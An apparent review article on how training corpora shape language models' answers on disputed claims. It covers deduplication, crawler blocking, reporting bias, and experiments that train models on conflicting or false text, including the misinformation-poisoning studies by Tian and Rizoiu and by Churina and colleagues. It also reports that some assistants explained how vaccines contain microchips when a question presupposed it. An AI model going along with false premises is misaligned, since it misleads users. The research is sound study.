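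When the same text appears in several sources, developers also have to choose which copy to keep. The K2 Team ranks its sources, placing Wikipedia, arXiv and the medical database PubMed above general web crawls. If 40 websites reproduce an abstract from PubMed, only the PubMed copy is kept.

Removing copies can also discard useful evidence. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weak tendency for heavily duplicated documents to be of higher quality. People sometimes copy a text because it is good, and by Goldman's reasoning such selective copies add some evidence.

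### Text that crawlers miss

Website owners can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research suggests that the major AI crawlers that promise to obey these files generally do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

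CCBot, the most relevant crawler for open corpora, collects pages for Common Crawl, the archive that Olmo 3's web text comes from. In May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites blocked it, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites. Popularity explains only part of the difference. Among the 10,000 or so most visited sites, the two groups were similarly restrictive, but further down the ranking the reputable sites were much more restrictive.

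The bans probably affect existing corpora less than one would expect from these percentages. Fewer than 5% of the reputable sites barred CCBot in September 2023, and older crawls still contain the articles CCBot collected before a site banned it. Olmo 3's web data ends in December 2024, so most of the news in it probably dates from before the bans. The bans should have a larger effect on models' answers about recent events.

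Some sites also refuse connections from crawlers that identify themselves, regardless of the rules in their robots.txt file. Reputable and misinformation sites refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot at almost the same rate, 24.8% and 25.6% respectively. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied what crawlers may collect and didn't examine any training data. A company can still license an archive that its crawler can't enter.

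Paywalls matter more for specialist literature. Olmo 3's PDF crawler obeyed robots.txt and didn't bypass paywalls, so it could collect a subscription journal's article only if someone had posted a free copy. The K2 Team's sources partly fill this gap by including large sets of abstracts alongside full papers. An abstract usually contains the conclusion but omits most of the methods and many of the caveats.

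### Press attention

Journalists also decide whose views reach the public, and their choices don't always follow expertise. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compares 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science with the 386 most cited climate scientists. It counts the English-language media articles through 2016 that featured members of each group, then repeats the count for the 224 contrarians who had published research on climate change and the 224 most cited scientists.

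| Articles counted | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All media, 386 people in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 386 in each group | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| All media, 224 in each group | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 in each group | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists overall, and all but 19 of the 8,542 extra articles came from outside the 30 mainstream outlets. Among people with research publications, the contrarians' lead nearly disappears. Petersen and colleagues put it at 1%, although their counts imply about 5%. When the comparison is limited to published people and mainstream outlets, the scientists were ahead by 38%. That lead is still small compared with the difference in research records, since the 224 scientists had published almost four times as many papers as the 224 contrarians and received 7.6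 times as many citations.

The way Petersen and colleagues built their lists probably exaggerates the contrarians' overall advantage. They took the contrarians from conference speakers, a contrarian report's lead authors and the profiles on a website that tracks climate disinformation, so many were on the list because they were publicly active. They chose the scientists by citations, and many highly cited scientists rarely talk to reporters. The median scientist appeared in 5 articles and the median contrarian in 22.5. An article that features a contrarian may be critical of them, so these figures are closer to counts of mentions than to a support ratio, and they don't show what fraction of climate coverage rejects the science.

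The finding about smaller outlets seems more robust, and it adds to the problem with crawlers. If reputable news sites keep barring AI crawlers while other sites stay open, a larger share of the text in new web crawls will come from the kinds of outlets that gave contrarians most of their extra coverage.

### What people leave unsaid

Even a complete archive would give a distorted picture, because people don't write about things in proportion to how common or well established they are. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared word counts from about a trillion words of web text with facts about the world. The text mentioned murdering almost four times as often as breathing, and people being late 15 times as often as being on time. It mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States a motorcycle was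 about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile travelled.

Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and they prefer subjects that readers find interesting. The bias also varies by genre, since encyclopedia and tabloid writers choose different things to report.

They also describe an earlier test of whether repetition indicates quality. People rated 480 general claims that a program had extracted from text. Claims found at least twice got better ratings than claims found once, but further repetition made little difference. The same program extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times and the reverse 126 times. The true claim made up only 72% of these extractions, though astronomers settled the question centuries ago. Some of the 126 may have come from sentences denying that the Sun revolves around the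 Earth, which the program could misread.

Gordon and Van Durme studied everyday knowledge, but their explanation should apply to specialists too. A geologist writing for other geologists has no reason to state that the Earth is billions of years old, but someone who believes it is 6,000 years old has a strong reason to write about its age. So direct statements about settled questions may come disproportionately from people who reject the answer and from those who reply to them.

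Text can imply a settled answer without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Similarly, a paper that dates a rock to two billion years ago implies that the Earth is at least that old. A count of documents that take a side on the Earth's age would miss that paper, but a model could still learn from it through next-token prediction.

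### Where specialists write most of the text

In many fields, experts write much of the text, so volume and expertise favor the same views. Olmo 3's mix contains about 320 times as many tokens from academic PDFs as from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Code makes up 6.9% of the mix, and programmers wrote most of it. The K2 Team's sources include court opinions, patents, philosophy papers and biomedical articles, which outsiders rarely write. On climate change, which gets heavy press coverage, Petersen and colleagues collected about 200,000 research papers and about 100,000 media articles. Neither collection was complete, so the ratio is only suggestive, but specialists clearly write a great deal even about a public controversy.

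As the theory above implies, this should help more with technical questions than with everyday ones. The categories in the published audits are too broad to show exactly where the balance changes. Wettig and colleagues' "health" category, for example, combines medicine with wellness, nutrition and veterinary science. To find the specialist share for a question about kidney transplants, someone would have to search the corpus for text on that subject and sort it by source.

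### Exposure and influence

These counts measure how much text of each type a model was trained on, but not what position the text takes. If we know that academic PDFs make up 13.6% of a corpus, we still don't know how many of them discuss magnet therapy or what they conclude.

These counts also don't show how strongly a given text affects the model's answers. When choosing data for the second stage, Ettinger and colleagues ran short trials in which they continued a model's training on 10 billion tokens, usually half web text and half the material under test. In one trial, 5 billion tokens of mathematical text, less than 0.1% of the volume of the main mix, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 38.2 points. The text had been written to improve scores on that test, and learning to solve word problems is different from taking a side in a dispute. Still, a small amount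 of text that closely matches the question and comes late in training can have far more influence than its share of the corpus would suggest.

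## Training experiments with conflicting claims

On the web, volume, style and source vary together, so counting text can't separate their effects. Experimenters can separate them by writing the conflicting texts themselves. They choose how many documents support each side, train a model on the mixture, and measure which side's claim the model gives the higher probability. Many invent the people and facts so that the model can't use what it learned earlier to choose between the claims. Most also start from an existing model and train it further on a small collection of documents, far less text than the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model.

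### Formal and casual text at equal volume

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on all the biographies. They tested which version of each fact the model preferred in short, plain sentences. A model with no preference would score 50%.

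| First style against second | First style preferred, all facts | Birth dates | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
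| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |

Formal text had a modest advantage over casual text, much of it from claims about birth dates. Newspaper articles and scientific reports tied, so this kind of preference would favor a specialist over a forum poster but not over a newspaper columnist. Three other base models also preferred newspapers to social media, with scores from 57% to 77%. In the Pythia family, a set of open models of different sizes, the preference grew with model size.

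When Li and colleagues worded the test sentences like a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time, about as often as before. This fits poorly with the theory above that a prompt resembling one type of source gives that type more weight. A single sentence about a stranger may contain too little evidence of style to matter, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on phrasing.

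### Trust that comes from agreement

Li and colleagues suspected that formal style had become a cue during the original training, because formal text tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this with cues that could not have appeared in that training. Each biography now began with "According to" and the name of a made-up newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For every person, the biographies attributed to group A conflicted with those attributed to group B.

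For some of the people, the corpus also contained biographies with no source, and the researchers controlled how many of these agreed with each group. For the rest, it contained only one biography from group A and one from group B. The test used these people because the corpus had no other text supporting either group's claims about them.

When the unsourced biographies were split evenly, the model had almost no preference between the groups. The larger the share that agreed with group A, the more the model preferred group A's account of the test people. This preference built up slowly. When nine in ten of the unsourced biographies agreed with group A, it levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

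In another version, the cue was a volume number instead of a name. Every biography cited the same publication, with volume numbers below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other, and the model learned to favour the range that agreed with the majority. The same method also changed the preference for newspapers over novels. Supporting text split evenly between the two erased the preference, and a nine-to-one majority for the novels reversed it.

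None of these people exist, so neither group of newspapers was more truthful. The groups differed only in how often other text agreed with them, and this was enough to make the model favour one group on new questions. The supporting biographies were rewordings of a single invented record, so by Goldman's argument their agreement adds no evidence.

How this would affect specialists depends on what else they write about. Medical journals agree with most other text about where the liver is and what insulin does, which should lead a model to give them some weight on disputed questions. But suppose a wellness magazine and a medical journal disagree about ten home remedies, and on nine of them most other pages side with the magazine. A model that learned from those nine would give the journal less weight because it had corrected popular mistakes, and would favour the magazine on the tenth remedy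 even if no one else had written about it.

Li and colleagues ran all these tests by training finished base models further on synthetic biographies. They lacked the resources to manipulate the original training corpus, so their explanation for the preference for formal text remains a hypothesis. The experiment with made-up newspapers shows that agreement can create a preference, but not that it created the preference for formal text.

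### Sources with a track record

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. In their training text, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different accounts of what each of 60 fictional chatbots did. For 40 of them, the text also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

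| Share of unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews on new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When the other text supported an outlet three times out of four, that outlet won more than nine times out of ten. One likely reason is that each test counted a whole answer, so a moderate lead in probability could produce a large lead in answers, as it does at low temperature. The result in the last row was 60% rather than the expected 50%. Results varied by about seven percentage points between the five training runs, so some of that gap may be chance.

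The test only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, but their early results were inconclusive.

A model might also learn more from a trusted source in later training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,000 famous people whose names they replaced with random aliases. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about the aliases, which showed, for example, that "xyz" was a queen. Separate lines linked each alias to a name, and each line began with one of two random strings of letters. Names that followed one string always fitted the answers, as Cleopatra fits the queen, while names that followed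 the other never did.

The second stage of training contained new aliases and links but no questions, so nothing indicated which links were correct. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better when the link began with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. The first stage had therefore changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

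In a further experiment, the strings were imperfect guides to which links were correct. When the strings were uninformative, the model absorbed links according to whether they fitted the questions and answers. When the strings were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than the fit. The model absorbed a wrong link from the usually reliable source more than a correct link from the usually unreliable one, even though the training questions contained evidence about both.

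The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with larger training batches, but accuracy on everything else also fell, so the cause is hard to identify. The effect disappeared when the name came before the alias.

On direct questions about whom an alias stood for, links that began with a completely new string did better than links that began with the reliable one. This result remains unexplained, though it went away when the researchers combined the two stages. They also have no conclusive explanation for the effect as a whole and have shown it only on toy data.

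*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both sets of experiments as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is the hypothesis that best explains why other text supports its statements. This description is useful if "supports" means only "agrees with". Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could provide seemingly consistent support, and so teach a model to trust the wrong sources.

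### Grouping truthful writers

Most web pages don't begin with a label that identifies a reliable source, so a model has to recognise careful writers from their text. According to the persona hypothesis, which Joshi and colleagues tested in the experiments above, it does so through features truthful writers share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. This would let it connect a cardiologist who is right about hearts with a geologist who is right about rocks.

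Their arithmetic experiment shows what can go wrong when truthful writers don't form a recognisable group. Each training example starts with a label for a simulated writer, followed by an equation with an invented symbol that has a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning is addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful writer gives 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, and an untruthful one gives 1. Three writers use all four symbols in training. Four others use only three of them, and the test is which meaning the model predicts they will give the fourth.

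In one corpus, two of the three complete writers were truthful about nearly everything and the third about almost nothing. The model predicted that a new writer would be as truthful about the fourth symbol as about the others. In the other corpus, each complete writer was truthful about two of the four symbols, with little overlap. The model predicted false answers about the fourth symbol even from the most truthful new writer, because the complete writer with the most similar record was wrong about it.

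Specialists resemble the writers in the second corpus. They know their own fields but may repeat common misconceptions about others, so a model can't group them by accuracy alone. They also share a way of writing, with citations, methods and carefully limited claims. A model could use that style to group them, but a supplement company can write in the same way. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features define the truthful group in real models, or whether those features are superficial. Their experiment also made grouping easier by labelling every writer.

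The same experiment suggests that the model may still represent the answer it doesn't give. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read answers from the model's internal activity just before it responded. The classifiers recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false one 79% to 96% of the time, whichever kind of writer the equation named. They recovered answers to an unrelated operation less than 50% of the time. The model appeared to compute both answers and then select one, which would help explain why a small amount of further training on truthful data can change so many answers.

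Larger models show a related pattern. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on 1,000 invented people with two conflicting biographies each, plus 1,000 people with one. Until about layer 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the model grew more certain of its answer at the same rate as a copy trained without the conflicts. After that, it became less certain, while the copy continued to grow more certain.

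Pham and colleagues then replaced part of the activity in a late layer with activity from the copy. In each model's best layer, this switched the answer to the other version in 21% to 67% of cases. For conflicts based on real-world facts, the range was 14% to about 43%. Conflicts that researchers write into a corpus may therefore be simpler than those in ordinary text, which is a reason for caution about all the experiments here that use invented biographies.

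### Scattered errors against one false rule

The experiments described so far gave both sides the same number of documents and varied the source. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) instead varied the kind of error. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. For example, the correct answer to "expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. In the scattered condition, the false solution contained a random slip that gave an answer such as 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, the false solutions to all problems of the same type contained the same mistake, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets.

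The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one false solution. This comparison is biased toward the correct solution when errors can take several forms. Suppose a model gives the correct answer half the probability, matching the corpus, and spreads the other half evenly over five possible errors. The correct answer is then more probable in every comparison, at 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model doesn't favor correct answers over false ones overall.

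Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every false solution that his program could have generated, an average of 12 per problem. The correct answer's share is its own probability divided by the total for the correct and all the false solutions. A model that only matches the corpus scores exactly 50%. For a model with 86 million parameters and scattered errors, the measures gave very different results:

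| Measure for the correct solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons won against the one false solution in the corpus | 87.4% |
| Share of probability against that one false solution | 77.6% |
| Share of probability against every possible false solution | 59.0% |

The first measure overstates the advantage over 50% by a factor of about four, and the second by a factor of about three. A real advantage of nine points remains, and a second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. Models of this size therefore put more probability on correct solutions than the frequencies in the text would imply. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, but part of this is due to a flaw in the measure, because very small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred. On the second corpus, the advantage appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters.

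The correct answer had no advantage over one consistent false rule at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and from 46.7% to 49.3% when both solutions had the same length. The correction for multiple errors makes no difference here because one rule produces only one false answer. Krestnikov also found no preference in Wikipedia paragraphs where he consistently replaced one name with another, such as "France" with "Japan".

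The title refers to his original explanation. A model can predict many solutions with one compact, correct rule, but it would have to memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is just as compact as the truth, so training would not favour the truth over it. This explanation is plausible and fits the main contrast, but neither of the two experiments he designed to confirm it did so.

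In one experiment, each problem's error came from one of two false rules, chosen at random, instead of a single rule. The correct solution's win rate rose from 47% to 79%, which an earlier version of the paper treated as central evidence for the explanation. But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% before the change and 47.8% after it, so the apparent effect came entirely from splitting the false side in two. In the other experiment, the false rule depended on increasingly long tables of numbers, and the correct answer's share didn't rise with the length of the table.

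As a result, Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims: that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe, that they do slightly worse than chance against a consistent false rule, and that the preference for correct answers exists at every model size. The second finding arose mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones. One exception to the remaining results is still unexplained. When a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a share of 55.6%.

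A later experiment tested whether an error has to be identical everywhere to escape correction, using models with 418 million to about three billion parameters. In one corpus, the false answer varied from problem to problem, but a digit in the problem determined it. Astrology has a similar structure, since its claims vary from person to person but can be predicted from their star signs. The correct answer's share was 55% to 57% when errors were random and 43% to 45% when the digit predicted them.

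The models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular false answer in the corpus, so they hadn't adopted the false rule outright. Krestnikov can't tell whether they had moved toward it or had become less confident in the arithmetic. But the result suggests that errors only need to be predictable to remove the correct answer's advantage.

### Changing the ratio

Krestnikov also varied how often the false rule appeared. A model with 3.5 million parameters favored the false answer in 53% of comparisons when true and false solutions were equally common. That share rose to 72% when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, 85% when 70% did, and 90% when 80% did. An ideal predictor would favor the more common rule every time, so the gradual rise probably reflects the imprecision of such a small model.

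Random errors gave a different result. When the corpus contained four random errors for each correct solution, the correct answers made up 20% of the text but received 36% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model. The other 64% was spread over an average of about eight possible errors, or roughly 8% each. When errors are spread out like this, a majority vote can find an answer that most writers missed. The correct solution still lost about a quarter of its comparisons with individual errors, so the model was wrong on many problems despite the favorable average.

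False claims might have less effect on a model that has already learned the correct facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 52 well-known facts and false versions of them, such as the claim that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote each claim in several styles, from social media posts to academic prose, and varied the fraction of false claims.

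| False claims in the new text | Answers that gave the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

Typically another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Of the remaining answers, roughly 10% were false in the first row and a little over 40% in the second. The answers therefore followed the ratio in the new text fairly closely. They leaned slightly toward what the models had learned earlier, but less than one might expect for facts that the original corpus must have stated many thousands of times.

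Preferences on individual questions changed less gradually, usually staying stable for a long stretch of training and then flipping quickly. When all the new text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is surprising if earlier repetition protects a fact. With only 52 facts, this difference could come from which ones were chosen. The new text contained nothing but these claims, so a more varied corpus might shift preferences less.

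Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that the result depends heavily on the test. They trained eight models with up to 48 billion parameters on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per fact. On direct questions, the models then preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time.

The researchers also had the models play a guessing game. A program showed eight city cards and asked seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program then picked the card that best fitted the answers. It picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often after false training than after the same amount of true training. It picked the right capital 3 to 26 points less often, partly because mixtures of true and false answers led to a third city. So a thousand repetitions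 of a sentence almost completely determined the answer to a closely similar question, but had much less influence when the same fact came up in another form.

Their second study used real text. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed with other text, with the passages making up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

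In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The count ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across the three training runs. Some answers repeated the claim about arrests without the inflated figure of 183, so a search for that number alone would have missed them. Misleading wording produced the claim even when the training text kept the correct figure of 24.

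### When a careful minority can win

In the tests of source names, each side had one biography or one outlet's account of the disputed facts. These tests show that a trusted source can win when volume is equal, but specialists are often outnumbered, which makes winning much harder. In the earlier example with 900 popular pages and 20 specialist papers, a specialist paper needed about 21 times the weight of a popular page to change the answer. None of these experiments has tested a trusted source that was outnumbered on the disputed claim.

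Style alone probably can't offset such a difference. At equal volume, Llama-2-7B preferred the newspaper version to the social media one in 61% of comparisons. Krestnikov's smallest model showed a 72% preference for a false rule that made up 60% of the solutions. The models and texts are too different for an exact comparison, but these results suggest that even a modest majority on the other side could outweigh the advantage of formal writing.

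A model is most likely to adopt the minority's answer on questions where other people make different mistakes from one another, such as a calculation or an obscure date. On such questions, correct solutions did well when they made up one in five of the total, without any sign of which source was reliable. A recognisable specialist style should help further if specialists agree with most other text on related questions, because the model can then learn to give that style more weight.

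Popular myths remove both advantages. About two-thirds of the documents in Dolma that take a position on whether magnet therapy relieves arthritis make the same claim, that it does. Krestnikov's smallest model preferred a consistent false rule with that much support in most comparisons. If those pages also agree with most other text about copper bracelets and detox diets, that agreement would teach a model to favor them over the reviews that contradict them.

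Even then, timing can help a minority. The bushfire posts made up less than 2% of the tokens but influenced many answers, probably because they came at the end of training and little else in the new text dealt with the subject. A developer could give careful sources the same advantage by placing them at the end of training.

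## Matching text counts to model answers

Experiments with invented people can show cause and effect, but it is hard to know how far their results apply to models trained on trillions of tokens of real text. Researchers can study more realistic conditions by taking a trained model whose training text is public, counting what that text contains on a subject, and checking whether the counts predict the model's answers. But they can't change one factor at a time with this method. Claims that are common on the web also tend to be true, well known and easy to learn, and any of these could explain a match between the counts and the answers.

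### Facts that nobody disputes

In an early study of this kind, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find names in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then matched the text to trivia questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten matching documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

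The number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, also predicted accuracy, but apparently only because common names appear together more often. Among questions with fewer than five documents containing both names, the single-name counts did not predict accuracy. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ordering for OLMo, an open model trained on Dolma. A measure of how regularly the model represents a fact correlated at 0.82 with how often the fact's two names occur together, and at 0.66 and 0.59 with how often each name occurs. This fits the theory above, in which text matters if it resembles the question.

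Kandpal and colleagues found that people did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. But those people had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so the result doesn't show whether rare facts are harder to remember.

In a second, more convincing check, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages, then trained another after removing all documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but changed little on questions that had few, where both models did badly. Having more relevant documents therefore seems to cause higher accuracy, not just correlate with it. But the experiment compared having relevant documents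 with having none, so it doesn't show what a model learns when 900 documents give one answer and 20 give another.

### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia and colleagues looked at claims with text on both sides. They estimated support ratios in Dolma, C4 and a third open corpus, RedPajama:

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
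| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy, a special diet, treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | – | 35% | 27,000 |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 29% | 0% | 33% | 390 |
| Chelation, which removes metals from the body, treats autism | 23% | 44% | 24% | 990 |
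| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | – | 4% | 7,000 |
| MMS, a bleach, treats autism | 6% | 58% | 5% | 120 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

They then asked four assistant models with 7 to 11 billion parameters two questions about each claim. One question was direct, such as "Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?" The other presupposed the claim, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" The models denied the claim in 85% of their answers to direct questions and supported it in 10%. When the question presupposed the claim, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. If each model answered each question once, supportive answers rose from about 5 out of 48 to about 15.

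People who explain how a treatment works usually believe that it does, so the second wording resembles believers' pages more than sceptics'. Post-training may also matter, because it teaches assistants to do as the user asks. Whatever the reason, a question's wording could change the answer even when the corpus was very lopsided. Only 4% of the documents in Dolma that take a side support the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and all four models denied it when asked directly. But when asked how vaccines contain microchips, two of them, Alpaca and Flan-T5, gave technical-sounding explanations. Extra training on medical text didn't clearly help. In models with such training, 17% of answers to direct questions supported the false claims, as did 27% of answers to questions that asked how.

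To compare ratios with counts, Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral response and 2 for support, then added the scores of the two answers on each claim. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with the total score was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the number of supporting documents. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, since training matches proportions. But with only twelve claims, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and both figures are well short of that.

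The researchers also split the claims into two halves of six, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. OLMo averaged 0.67 in the high half and 0.33 in the low half, a difference of two points in total, or one supportive answer. Alpaca averaged 1.50 and 0.50, a difference equivalent to three supportive answers. When the researchers split the claims by count instead, OLMo's two averages were equal, and Alpaca's was higher in the low-count half.

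Two claims are more informative than these averages. Magnet therapy and fluoride had the highest support ratios, and none of the three models with public corpora denied either claim. For nine of the twelve claims, most documents in Dolma that take a side oppose the claim, so a model that copied the majority and a model that had learned the medicine would both deny it. The two would answer differently only on magnets, fluoride and Gerson therapy. The answers on magnets and fluoride suggest copying, although two claims are weak evidence.

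The ratios are rough. GPT-4o sorted at most 100 documents for each claim, and many took no side. Even if all 100 had taken a side, a ratio of 66% would have a margin of error of about nine points. The C4 figure for MMS is based on an estimated eight supporting documents, which may be why it is so far from the other two. Many of the unclassifiable documents were low-quality pages that largely duplicated one another. The researchers suggest counting only unique documents in future, which would also come closer to counting independent sources, as Goldman's argument requires.

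They also sorted the supporting documents by source. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few from research papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. So when a model repeats one of these claims, it is probably following popular writing. They didn't test whether giving research papers more weight than blogs would match the models' answers better. That would be the most direct test of whether models give specialists extra weight, and it could use the same documents.

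### Specialist writing that never reaches the corpus

Doctors write an enormous amount that no web crawler can collect. Their hospital notes are confidential and full of shorthand, so the same study used shorthand to measure how much of this writing models have learned from. Jia and colleagues chose 100 abbreviations from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and asked models what each one meant. These are four of them:

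| Abbreviation | Meaning | Occurrences in hospital notes | Documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| MMM | moist mucous membrane | 168,801 | 1 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| GBM | glioblastoma, a brain tumour | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Across the 100 abbreviations, frequency in the notes had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with frequency in Dolma. Glioblastoma is a common subject of research and news, but doctors write AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") mainly in patient notes, which are rarely published. Seven of the twelve documents with AVSS came from commercial health sites. Every model with an open corpus failed the AVSS question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose corpus is not public, answered it correctly and got 96% of the whole test right.

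The doctors' usage is common in their profession but nearly absent from the corpus. No popular misconception competes with it, so removing every unreliable website would not help, but adding the missing text probably would. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that its developers trained further on hospital notes and biomedical papers, scored 84% on the test, compared with 61% for the original model.

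Model size also matters. The LLaMA models, all trained on similar text, scored 54% at 7 billion parameters and 71% at 65 billion, and the larger ones did better on terms that appear in few documents. Most studies that match counts to answers use small or old models, because those have public corpora, so they may overstate how much today's largest models depend on repetition.

In a second test, which covered 147 meanings of 59 abbreviations, the number of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with accuracy. These correlations are much stronger than the result for the disputed claims and come from a larger sample. They dropped to between 0.44 and 0.66 when the researchers used raw counts, which include pages where "CA" means California instead of cancer.

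A model's own corpus did not consistently predict its accuracy better than other corpora did. OLMo's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with counts from Dolma, its own corpus, and at 0.70 with counts from C4. LLaMA 7B's accuracy correlated at 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, which closely matches its training text, and at 0.64 with counts from Dolma. The RedPajama counts were less precise because the researchers had to borrow some estimates from the other two corpora. But Kandpal and colleagues also found that different corpora gave similar counts for trivia, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 among five corpora.

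This similarity helps anyone trying to guess what a closed model has learned, since any large English web corpus gives roughly the right ordering. It also weakens the case that the counts explain the answers, because anything that makes a term common across the whole web, such as its importance or simplicity, would produce the same correlations.

### Political positions

The highest correlations come from politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents from six sets of training text. Only about 5% of documents in the pretraining corpora had a clear political leaning, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the text for instruction training, there were 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

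A language model also judged whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, including a larger welfare state, tighter limits on migration, and more environmental protection. The score for each policy was the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing, divided by the sum of the two. This is the support ratio on a different scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.5.

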